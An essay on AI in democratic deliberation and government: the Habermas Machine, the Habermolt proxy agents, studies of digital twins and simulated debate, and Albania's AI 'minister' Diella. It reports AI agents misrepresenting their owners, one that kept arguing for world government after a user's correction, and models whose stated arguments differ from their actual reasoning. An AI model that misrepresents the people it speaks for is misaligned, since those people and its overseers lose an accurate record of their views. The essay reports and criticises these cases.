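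The defence is that privacy protects participants from worrying about what the others will think of them and from being dominated by whoever talks loudest. People who are shy or hold unpopular views may be better off than at a public meeting. Tessler and colleagues concede that the format may do little to build trust and empathy, and leave open whether agreements last without them.

The format gives everyone the same time and the same number of votes, so participation is more equal than in most town meetings. But participants see each other's reasons only in a model's wording, which badly weakens the exchange of reasons that deliberative theorists care about.

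Both effects depend on how people use the tool. A mediator could show the machine's draft to people in the same room and let them argue about it. Similarly, Tessler and colleagues propose that human facilitators edit its drafts.

### Who sets the question

Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object that "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems, depoliticises democracy. They argue that treating AI as the answer to citizens' assemblies being slow, small and expensive ignores who owns the technology, who chooses the topics, and how people without money or influence can gain power. They think such people need parties, trade unions and social movements to gain power, whereas the Habermas Machine deals only with separate individuals.

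The experiments illustrate the problem of choosing topics. A language model generated the questions from the researchers' examples, one of which asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read. The researchers then removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a government that did the same could keep its most embarrassing failures off the agenda. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that participants could choose their own questions, so this fault is easy to correct.

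Oleart and Palomo Hernández also describe a European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds, which they observed in 2023. The organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles for an online session, but the goggles created obstacles for older people and added nothing to the discussion. In the end, the session took place almost entirely by video call. They call the panel's recommendations "very business-friendly".

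Much of this objection applies to citizens' assemblies in general, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't show that the tool can serve only isolated individuals. A tenants' union with 5,000 members could use it politically, to draft demands and then bargain with landlords over them. The objection is stronger when a government runs the process, picks the question and decides what to do with the answer.

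### A compass for the public

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. Polls, elections and AI summaries can all offer reasonable representations of it, which respond to what people think but remain fallible and open to revision. The five residents illustrate this dependence on procedure, since they "wanted" a platitude, an exemption for weekend workers, or free weekends, depending on the list of candidates and one prediction.

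Riker drew a bleaker conclusion from similar results about voting. Revel and Pénigaud think a society still needs pictures of itself to govern itself, and they judge those pictures by two criteria. People must be able to recognise themselves in the pictures, and the process should lead people to reflect on their own views in light of other people's. An ordinary opinion poll may meet the first criterion, but it doesn't meet the second. The Habermas Machine comes a little closer to meeting the second, because writing a critique makes people think about a statement that includes other people's concerns.

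Revel and Pénigaud conclude that people should treat these summaries as compasses, which suggest directions without fixing the route. A summary might show, for example, that rival groups share an assumption, or that they disagree about values rather than facts. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using summaries to make binding decisions or to justify decisions politicians have already made. Tessler and colleagues likewise intend the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject.

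But a statement can have a lot of influence without being binding. A council that wanted to charge drivers at weekends could run the process several times, publish the most favourable statement and announce that residents had found common ground. Residents who disagreed would then have to argue against what appeared to be their own opinion. To prevent this, the council would have to commit to the question and the number of runs in advance, and publish every result.

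### People who lose

Some people will oppose the decision however good the process is. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* credits democracy with having "institutionalize[d] losing", since the losers keep their standing and can try to reverse the decision later. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent", which is a form of perceived legitimacy.

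Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system to encourage losers' consent without seeking consensus. An AI interviewer first talks with each person for 45 minutes about her life, her work and her views on policy. Users then explore a chart on which each interviewee appears as a cartoon figure. A language model places each figure by the person's predicted support for a proposal and the relevance of her experiences. It correctly predicted which side a person was on about 82 percent of the time. Clicking on a figure plays recordings of that person describing her experiences. Users have to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support.

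To test the system, the researchers randomly divided 181 people in the United States into four groups. One group did the interview and saw the chart, one only did the interview, one only saw the chart, and one did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of US$30 an hour, and then learned the result.

The researchers fixed the results in advance so that every participant lost every vote, because people examine a procedure's fairness most closely when they lose. They also selected the profiles on the chart so that average support matched the announced result. Participants on either side of the US$30 wage question therefore saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them.

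The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of each part alone compared with doing neither. An effect of 0.71 would move an average participant above about 76 percent of the comparison group.

| | Chart | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | +0.77 | No clear effect |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 | No clear effect |
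| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |

The evidence for the chart's two smaller effects is weaker, since each would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time if the chart made no difference. People who saw the chart also found others more rational and worthy of respect, but they weren't significantly more willing to talk to them. The chart seems to have made defeat easier to accept, but it didn't measurably change people's support for the policies.

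### Being heard and appearing to be heard

The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on whether they trusted the process. It should have increased trust if losers accept a decision because somebody listened to them. The chart increased trust by about 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more badly to losing. That would mean people accept defeat more easily when they have contributed less, but with only about 45 people in each group, the explanation remains a guess.

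Part of the chart's effect came from true information about why others disagreed, which participants got by listening to recordings of real people. One participant reconsidered a preference for hiring locals first after hearing a healthcare worker describe labour shortages. Hearing an opponent's reasons also gives losers part of the justification that Lafont demands for them.

But nobody's vote could affect the result, and trust rose anyway. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, then heard their own recording on the chart and concluded that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the percentages were not, because the researchers had chosen which profiles to show. A government could similarly simulate equal participation by selecting sincere testimony from real citizens to support a decision it had already made.

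Besides a sympathetic hearing, participants wanted to know who had voted and how, to read why a proposal had failed, and to be able to revise proposals or vote again. One objected that majority support was "not a reason". Another, who had seen neither part of the system, was willing to respect a decision but expected to be able to protest against it.

The study can't separate the effect of being heard from the effect of appearing to be heard, because no participant had any real influence. Another experiment could show everyone the same screens but count the votes of only half the participants. If both halves accepted defeat equally readily, their acceptance would not be evidence that anyone had listened to them. A council would then have to give the losers something they could check, such as a record of how the result would change without their contributions.

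## AI representatives that deliberate in a person's place

The Habermas Machine reduces the work of mediation, but every participant still has to write, read and rank statements. Most people will never spend an evening deliberating about a road charge. Some researchers therefore want to give each person an AI agent that learns their views and takes part in their place.

César Hidalgo, a physicist then at MIT, made an early proposal of this kind in 2018, which he called augmented democracy. Every citizen would have a software agent that learned her views from data she chose to share, then voted on legislation as it predicted she would. In 2024 he tested part of the idea with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, using policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Their language models predicted a person's choices better than the assumption that she always agrees with her side's candidate.

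Hidalgo's agents would only vote. Agents on Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues describe in *HABERMOLT* (2026), also write opinions and propose statements for others to endorse.

### How a representative works on Habermolt

Suppose the hospital cleaner who drives to her Sunday shift signs up. An agent interviews her in a chat and keeps notes on her values in a text file, which she can read and edit. She also decides how often it should look for new deliberations. When one opens on weekend road charges, the agent judges whether it knows her well enough to join. If it does, it goes through three steps:

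1. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences for her, based on its notes.
2. It can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement for the whole group, if it thinks an important position is missing.
3. It ranks all the statements that agents have proposed, and the website picks a winner by the Schulze method.

She can also send the agent into a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her about the topic first.

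"Deliberate" overstates what these agents do. They don't talk to each other, and they write opinions based on their owners' profiles, not in reply to anyone's argument. The objection in Communications of the ACM that finding consensus without human interaction isn't deliberation applies more strongly here than to the Habermas Machine, whose users at least write their own opinions.

A deliberation stays open until its creator closes it. When an agent proposes a new statement, the website puts it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking until that participant's agent moves it. The winning statement can therefore depend partly on rankings that no person or agent made.

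The cleaner can inspect everything afterwards. She can edit or withdraw the opinion, have the agent rewrite it, or change the ranking, and the website recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her the contribution that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

### What its builders found

When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They first checked whether agents working alone expressed distinct views. Opinions in the same deliberation had an average textual similarity of 0.745 (out of a maximum of 1) when agents wrote them from memory, and 0.649 when agents had interviewed their owners on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions.

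Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic is replacing the view of the person it represents. That is plausible, but they had only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who complete an interview may already hold more distinctive views.

They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations, using two AI judges rather than asking the users. Habermolt's method produced the most representative statements, but they were vague. On a five-point scale of how easily an official could act on them, they averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that agents don't recognise such specific statements as their own, but the judges disagreed sharply. One found that the specific statement beat a plain summary for 26 percent of agents, while the other found that it did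 so for 87 percent.

The most worrying result is that only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have read their opinions and agreed with them. The stakes were also low, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), by two of Habermolt's builders, acknowledges that people won't check an agent if the outcome changes nothing.

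Users who corrected their agents often wanted to tone them down. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' strong language may come partly from their instructions, which forbid hedging and ban the word "however". Another user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

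When an owner corrects her agent, the correction usually changes the agent's notes, and so its future opinions, but it doesn't change what the agent has already said in similar deliberations. She has to find those earlier opinions herself, which gets harder the more the agent does for her.

### How well a model can know one person

In 2024 a team led by Joon Sung Park interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and had a language model answer surveys as each of them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the model's relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, was 85 percent. People don't give identical answers when they take a survey twice, so the team divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. If people match themselves 80 percent of the time, a relative accuracy of 85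 percent means the model gets 68 percent of answers right.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reported less encouraging results from a larger set of tests. Models given rich information about a person were only modestly more accurate than the same models without it. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the person's own, which would account for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

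A model can be accurate on average and still capture almost nothing about how individuals differ. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 residents want to keep the library open. A model that answers "keep it open" for everyone is right 90 percent of the time but misrepresents all ten dissenters. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models' predictions stayed close to the average. GPT-4 was the best exception, but only for some traits.

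Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, measured how much of this variation disappears. They gave a model 640 fictional Korean profiles and asked it questions from national surveys, including which two priorities from a list mattered most. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two simulated respondents.

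### Predicting an answer and changing one's mind

A proxy that predicts its owner's present opinion may still fail to predict what she would think after a good discussion. Even if it did, nobody would have persuaded her of anything. She changes her mind for the right reasons when she hears an argument, sees that it is relevant, and revises her view because of it.

In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues used six language models to simulate the panel's discussion. For each model, they created 498 agents from real survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. At first, 57 percent of the real panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction, but among the agents the figure ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. After three days of deliberation,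 59 percent of the real panel wanted to resume construction, while all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it.

These agents knew only a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, so a proxy built from a long interview might do better. Their failure to respond to each other is more troubling. When Jang and colleagues hid the other agents' contributions, so that each agent saw only its own, the final results stayed within nine points of those from the debates. In another test, the researchers gave each agent an argument against its position. Between 81 and 93 percent of agents switched sides when the researchers labeled the argument as the agent's own earlier statement. In every model, fewer switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. An agent that responds to arguments on their merits shouldn't depend so heavily on the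 label.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on twelve topics. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as the human ones, scoring 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98. But the agents started with only about a third as much diversity of views as the people did, and their views moved slightly further apart during deliberation, while people's views moved closer together.

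Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's policy preferences fit their reasons. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings, then take the gap between the two:

Index = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Two people who disagree about everything can still score well, as long as they disagree about policy as much as about considerations. Human assemblies raised their score by about 0.10 on average. AI groups given detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised theirs by about 0.03, and their scores fell on some ethical questions, such as a policy on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

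In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints drawn from real participants' answers. The agents came to agree more about considerations but no more about policies, whereas people had converged more on policies. Flechtner infers that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences. But if they had, their reasons should have fit their preferences better afterwards, and they didn't. The agents may instead have conceded each other's points without changing their conclusions, which would be just as bad in a representative.

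Flechtner lists Habermolt among the projects that assume AI agents reason roughly as citizens would. Its builders could answer that they leave it to each agent's owner to change her mind, since she can read the result and revise her opinion. But they admit they can't tell whether a revision means she changed her mind or her agent misrepresented her.

### If the proxy is right 95 percent of the time

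None of these studies found a proxy anywhere near 95 percent accurate on an individual's political views. On the aggregative view, using a perfect proxy would lose nothing, because it would register the same preferences as its owner. Low and colleagues cite a standard by Daniel Jarrett and others that fits this view, under which a faithful digital representative leads to the same collective outcome as the person would have.

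A proxy that votes as its person would 95 percent of the time satisfies an aggregative theorist if its mistakes are random. Suppose 52 percent of a million voters support a proposal. The proposal will still pass with about 51.8 percent of the proxies' votes, because the errors on each side nearly cancel out. But if all the mistakes favour the opponents, support falls to 47 percent and the proposal fails. Millions of proxies running on one company's model could easily share a bias like this. An aggregative theorist therefore needs to know which way proxies err as well as how often.

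Lafont would object even to a perfect AI proxy. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens must be able to endorse the reasons for the laws and policies that bind them. She calls it blind deference when people have to accept whatever others decide, with no control over the decision and no grounds for expecting it to match what they would think on reflection. She makes this objection even to citizens' assemblies, because non-members would have to accept conclusions reached in a discussion they took no part in.

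The problem remains when a person defers to a proxy that models her, because the proxy models what she thinks before she has heard the arguments. Suppose that a good discussion would reverse her view on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A proxy that is 95 percent accurate about her present views would match her considered views on only about 77. It would match them on 76 of the 80 questions on which she wouldn't change her mind, and on 1 of the 20 on which she would, because it was wrong about her present view there. She also can't tell which questions the proxy gets right without thinking about them herself.

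The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that people build civic habits by arguing things through and may lose them if an agent does the arguing. This worry applies most to people who would otherwise have taken part.

Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the standard work on the subject, that a representative must do more than resemble the person represented. She thought two other definitions were incomplete, one of a representative as someone with authority to act for others, and one as someone who must answer to them afterwards. In her account, a representative acts in people's interests and is responsive to them. The representative uses independent judgement, but should not normally end up at odds with the people she represents, and owes them an explanation when she does.

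A stranger who could predict a person's vote with 95 percent accuracy would have no right to cast it. Someone who signs up for a Habermolt agent does give it some authority, although it can then join deliberations she has never heard of. The 5 percent of votes that an agent gets wrong are harder to justify. A member of parliament who votes against her constituents' wishes that often can defend those votes as good judgement, and her constituents can vote her out if they disagree. The agent's votes are only mistakes, and although its owner can delete it, doing so doesn't hold anybody responsible for them.

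### When some people get worse proxies

An average accuracy of 95 percent can hide large differences between people. Suppose a city votes by proxy on whether to run more night buses. Four-fifths of residents have proxies that are 98 percent accurate, but the other fifth, many of whom work nights, have proxies that are only 83 percent accurate. Errors are random within each group.

| | Share of residents | Accuracy of proxies | Residents in favour | Proxy votes in favour |
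|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most residents | 80% | 98% | 45% | 45.2% |
| Others, many on night shifts | 20% | 83% | 75% | 66.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 95% | 51% | 49.5% |

A majority of residents wants the buses, but the proxies vote the buses down. Each resident has one vote, but a wrong vote cancels out someone else's correct one. On average, a proxy with accuracy *a* therefore gives its owner 2*a* − 1 of a vote, which is 0.96 for most residents and 0.66 for the others. The others have about two thirds as much influence, so the two groups don't participate as equals.

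People with unusual views or too little time for long interviews are likely to get the worst proxies. Interviews seem to help, since *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that they reduced demographic bias in the 2024 simulations. A public body could pay people for their time, and it should at least publish how accurate the proxies are for each group. It would also need to stop anyone from sending in several agents, which Habermolt's builders acknowledge is a weakness of their own system.

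### Whether a flawed proxy is better than none

The best argument for proxies is that most people have no say in most of the decisions that affect them. Citizens' assemblies seat a few dozen people at a time. Habermolt's builders say they want only to represent people who were too expensive to invite, not to replace anyone already taking part. In the night-bus vote, a proxy worth 0.66 of a vote gives someone less say than voting in person but more than not voting. A city could therefore let anyone vote in person and use proxies only for people who have asked for one and don't turn up.

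Elected representatives are imperfect proxies too. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American state politicians from both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. A voter can't directly correct her representative's error and usually has to wait years to replace him, whereas she can correct an AI proxy in a minute and dismiss it the same day. However, a politician can hear an argument in committee, change his mind and explain why, which the agents in these studies did badly or not at all.

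Pitkin demands that representatives be answerable, and an AI agent partly meets this demand because its owner can revoke its authority at any time. But revocation helps only if she can use it before a decision takes effect. She can withdraw an opinion from a website and change the result at once, but a council can't easily cancel a bus contract it has already signed.

A record of arguments would help with Lafont's objection, since the cleaner can't endorse reasons she hasn't seen. It would also let her demand the explanation Pitkin thinks she is owed. Habermolt keeps only part of such a record. It shows the opinion and the ranking, but the agent's instructions require a bare list, so the owner can't see why the agent preferred one statement to another. Asking the agent for reasons wouldn't fully solve this, because Henselmans and colleagues found that the argument a model presents often differs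 from the one in its reasoning.

Having the owner review each vote before the agent casts it does the most to answer Lafont's objection, and it also lets her catch errors. Team Mirai, a Japanese party, uses a chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, and the party receives a summary only after the citizen confirms that it matches her experience, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). But if an owner needs 20 minutes to consider the arguments for each vote, 100 votes a year will take her more than 33 hours, which is time the agent was supposed to save her.

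The designers also have to decide what happens when a person doesn't review her AI representative's vote. If the vote counts anyway, a system with users like Habermolt's will mostly record opinions that those users haven't corrected and may not have read. If it doesn't count, only people with time to spare will take part, as at a public meeting. A council could reduce the harm by reporting reviewed and unreviewed votes separately and treating the unreviewed ones as a non-binding forecast of opinion.

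## Albania's AI minister and who answers for decisions

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in his government. Its job was to clean up public procurement, the process by which the state chooses companies to build roads and supply hospitals. A year later, the country's Constitutional Court ruled that Diella had never been a minister but left the arrangement in place.

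### From help desk to cabinet

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for permits and certificates. AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for Information Society, built it with help from Microsoft. Diella had the face and voice of the Albanian actor Anila Bisha, dressed in folk costume.

The virtual minister's promotion took two presidential decrees. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister on 12 September 2025 in decree 331, and the Council of Ministers (the cabinet) three days later in decree 333. Both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it functions, according to Radio Nacional (2026).

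Rama promised procurement entirely free of corruption. He argued that AI would limit officials' discretion, and with it their opportunities for nepotism (Tirana Times, *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*, 2026). This could work for some parts of a tender, since a program can reject late bids and add up prices consistently. But an official still has to write the specification, and can favor a friend's company by requiring equipment that only that company sells.

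Diella addressed parliament by video on 18 September. Rama told the deputies that the decree had placed Diella among his own responsibilities, so it could speak only during his speaking time. According to *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, the avatar said that people had called it unconstitutional because it was not human, and that this "has hurt me". It also claimed to embody a minister's duties at least as strictly as any human colleague, and said it had issued 36,000 stamped documents to citizens. The deputies could not question the video or whoever had written or approved its words.

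It is unclear what Diella has decided since then. It issued the 36,000 documents as an assistant, which mostly involves finding the right record. The Constitutional Court described it as an instrument for processing procurement data faster, and press accounts of the ruling don't name any contract it has awarded. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, the avatar's remarks included a promise of trained AI teams in every ministry. Rama joked there that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". The joke points to a real problem, because governments themselves often corrupt procurement and this safeguard belongs to the head of the government.

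In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest at the request of anti-corruption prosecutors, who suspected them of rigging tenders. The suspicion doesn't prove that they did so, or that anyone tampered with Diella. But the case shows that Rama's argument leaves out the people who configure the software and supply its data. They gain some of the discretion that the government takes away from procurement officers, and they may also have friends who own companies.

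Bisha sued in February 2026. She says her contract allowed AKSHI to use her image only for the e-Albania assistant, and that nobody asked her about using it for a minister. She named the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama as defendants, and asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend the AI minister until a final ruling. The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless but welcomed the chance to resolve it in court. Her claim concerns consent and personal data, so the government could probably satisfy it by giving Diella a different face.

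### Why the Court found nothing to annul

Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party made a more fundamental challenge, asking the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reports that the Court took up the case on 26 May 2026, on the documents alone. The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

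The judges considered three possible grounds for hearing the case:

- **Review of general rules.** The Court can test a rule against the constitution if it applies generally. These passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and didn't by themselves create any powers or institutions.
- **Disputes over powers.** The Court can decide which state institution holds a power. One fifth of parliament's 140 deputies can bring some kinds of case, but the Court held that these deputies had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.
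- **Eligibility for office.** The Court can check whether an office-holder meets the constitutional requirements. Whatever the decrees called it, Diella was not a "concrete constitutional functionary", in the words that Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren "Diella", por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* quotes in Albanian.

The Court called Diella a program with no physical form, legal capacity or ability to act independently, so the rules about who may become a minister don't apply to it. It isn't a ministry either, because a ministry has its own organisation, assets and legal responsibility, according to passages of the judgment in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

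Although the Court declined to decide the merits, it set out some principles for the use of AI in government. Technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, which belong by law to particular bodies and officials. Those officials remain responsible for whatever they do through an AI system and can't use the system as an excuse. A public body also needs a clear legal basis for using AI, human supervision, protection against discrimination and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. The Court's approach to responsibility is much better than the one in the Australian ruling *Pintarich*, which let a tax office disown its automated letter.

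But the Court did not say whether Diella meets these conditions. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) reports that Diella's appointment remains in force, which is slightly absurd because on the Court's reading there was no appointment.

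Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have ruled on the merits and annulled the passages, because they held that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) adds that they found Diella's title in conflict with the laws on how the cabinet and the state administration work, and therefore more than a political choice or a question of image.

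The majority can reasonably answer that giving a ministerial title to something that cannot hold office has no legal effect, so a court doesn't need to examine its qualifications, and voters can draw their own conclusions. But the AI system would also be processing tenders, and a title can affect how people behave even if it has no legal force. A junior procurement officer may find it harder to reject a recommendation from "the minister" than one from a spreadsheet, especially when the prime minister has called that minister his daughter.

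### Three tests of accountability

The Court settled who is legally responsible, but that does not yet make anyone accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens set out the standard test, which has three parts: information, debate (in which a forum questions the official and passes judgement) and consequences. A minister who publishes every document but never takes questions fails this test, as does one who answers questions but cannot lose her job.

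Diella fails all three requirements of explanation, debate and consequences. A language model's account of why a bid lost may leave out what actually produced its answer. Parliament had no debate with Diella, which appeared only in a video during Rama's speaking time. A later version could take questions live, and might be better informed than some ministers, but it still couldn't face consequences. Engineers can correct it or switch it off, which may prevent the next error, but the prospect of being corrected or switched off gives the system no reason to take care.

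The Special Court against Corruption and Organized Crime suspended Belinda Balluku from office while she was Albania's deputy prime minister and energy minister. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court left the suspension in force, which increased the pressure on parliament to act on prosecutors' requests in her case (Tirana Times, *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling*, 2026). Whatever the outcome, every other minister saw that a court can take away a minister's power. This is why the dissenting judges wanted a natural person in the post.

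Rama is better placed to answer for decisions. Parliament can question him and remove him, voters can dismiss him, and the ruling means he can't blame the software. But his party holds a majority of the seats, and one bad road contract is unlikely to bring down a government. He also may not have the information to explain a decision, and would have to ask AKSHI if a builder wanted to know why his bid lost.

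AKSHI's engineers know how the system works and presumably have its records, but they don't answer to parliament for individual contracts. The person who does face political consequences lacks that information. People at the agency face consequences only if they break the law. Prosecutors can hold its managers to account, as the house arrests showed, but a criminal court will not consider whether Diella gives too much weight to price and too little to a company's safety record, since choosing poor weights isn't a crime.

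Bovens describes a related problem, which he calls the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that an outsider can't tell whom to blame. Diella adds to this problem. Suppose the health ministry follows Diella's recommendation when it buys ambulances. Under ordinary procurement rules the ministry should answer for the choice because it is the buyer, but under the decrees Rama is responsible for how Diella functions. The ministry can blame the recommendation, Rama can reply that the ministry was free to reject it, and both can blame AKSHI. The Court's principle that the competent official remains responsible would settle this only if one named official had to sign each decision, had enough time and evidence to reject Diella's advice, and kept a record of what Diella recommended.

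### Who could still challenge Diella

A company that loses a tender can complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission and then go to court. It could use the Constitutional Court's principles there, for example by arguing that no clear law allowed Diella to score its bid. But it would need to know that Diella had scored the bid, and it would struggle to dispute the score without the reasons for it. Even if it won, it might only get that one tender rerun. Robodebt showed that a government can lose many individual cases and keep using the same method.

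Taxpayers are in a weaker position. They pay for an overpriced road but didn't bid to build it, so they can't contest the tender. Their representatives might have brought the case for them, but the Court has now turned those representatives away.

One judge in the majority agreed in a separate opinion that the passages about Diella were not general rules, but thought the Court should have stopped there. The deputies had not asked it to settle a dispute over powers or examine anyone's eligibility. Parties usually can't relitigate a question once a court has decided it, so he warned that by answering these extra questions, the majority may have made it harder for people to get access to the Court in future.

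The majority's defenders can reply that limits on a court's jurisdiction are also part of fair procedure, and that judges who exceed those limits to stop an unwise decree exercise power nobody gave them. Parliament could regulate Diella by statute and would be a more democratic forum than the court, but Rama's party controls it. The ruling therefore leaves the opposition without an obvious forum, of the kind Pettit wanted, in which to contest whether Albania may have an AI minister at all.

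### Whether popularity would settle the matter

Rama could try to answer all this with a poll showing, say, that 70 percent of Albanians trust Diella more than the officials who used to run tenders. Such a result wouldn't be surprising in a country with so many procurement scandals. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 percent of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm.

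Such a poll would measure perceived legitimacy, which a government needs to some degree. But it would not authorise Diella, because a poll records people's opinions without giving them control. Albania held a general election in May 2025, four months before Rama announced his AI minister, so voters had no chance to consider the appointment. Public approval also wouldn't remove the need to give the losing ambulance company a hearing.

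The experiments suggest that people's approval only partly tracks the quality of a procedure, which limits its use as evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich randomly assigned 572 people to read about decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants considered AI on its own illegitimate and thought politicians acting alone gave citizens the most say. But they rated the quality of the process and its results no differently when politicians used AI than when they acted alone. A government that wanted to avoid complaints would therefore keep a politician visibly involved.

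Public opinion depends less than it should on whether the politician does anything. In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin showed people short descriptions of public decisions and randomly varied details such as the kind of decision, the safeguards and the errors. People saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human oversaw them, even if the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was largest for serious matters such as parole and healthcare. If Green is right about human oversight, it reassures people even though it often doesn't work.

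People do care how a decision is made when they know, though. In a similar study of decisions by companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Martin and Waldman found that notices and impact statements did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate. An appeals process did help when the outcome was bad. But if a company used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race, neither an appeals process nor a good outcome made up for it. The researchers told participants which factors the company had used, whereas a real applicant may never find out.

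### How a cue can replace a procedure

Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, did much to establish that people care about process. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on feeling fairly treated than on getting what they wanted, and those who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. In later work he emphasised a chance to speak, neutral decision-makers, respectful treatment and explanations that people can understand.

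These findings support the proceduralists' view of what people value. Officials could also use them to imitate fair treatment, since Tyler measured how fair the treatment felt. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley showed in 1990 that people can feel fairly treated without influencing the decision. They gave students a task with a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when they could no longer change the target, still thought it fairer than did those who couldn't comment.

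Speaking may have some value even when it changes nothing, because listening to a person shows her respect. A town that invites comments after signing the contract might claim to offer this. But most people who speak at a hearing think they're helping to decide something, and the town doesn't show them respect if it has misled them about that. The losers' consent study similarly found that trust rose among people whose votes could not affect the result.

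Explanations work in much the same way. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to push in at a photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent if she said only that she had to make copies, which is no reason at all. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason did no better than none (24 percent for each), while the real one raised agreement to 42 percent. People seem to examine reasons more closely when more is at stake for them. An empty explanation may therefore be less likely to satisfy a claimant who has lost her benefit than a taxpayer who glances at a press release about a tender.

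In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues used fictional descriptions of decisions in schools to test whether openness increases public trust, as its advocates often hope. Openness did make people more willing to accept how a decision was made. But decision-makers who met behind closed doors and carefully justified the result afterwards usually won as much acceptance as those who opened the whole process. Full openness won more only when the discussion came close to the deliberative ideal.

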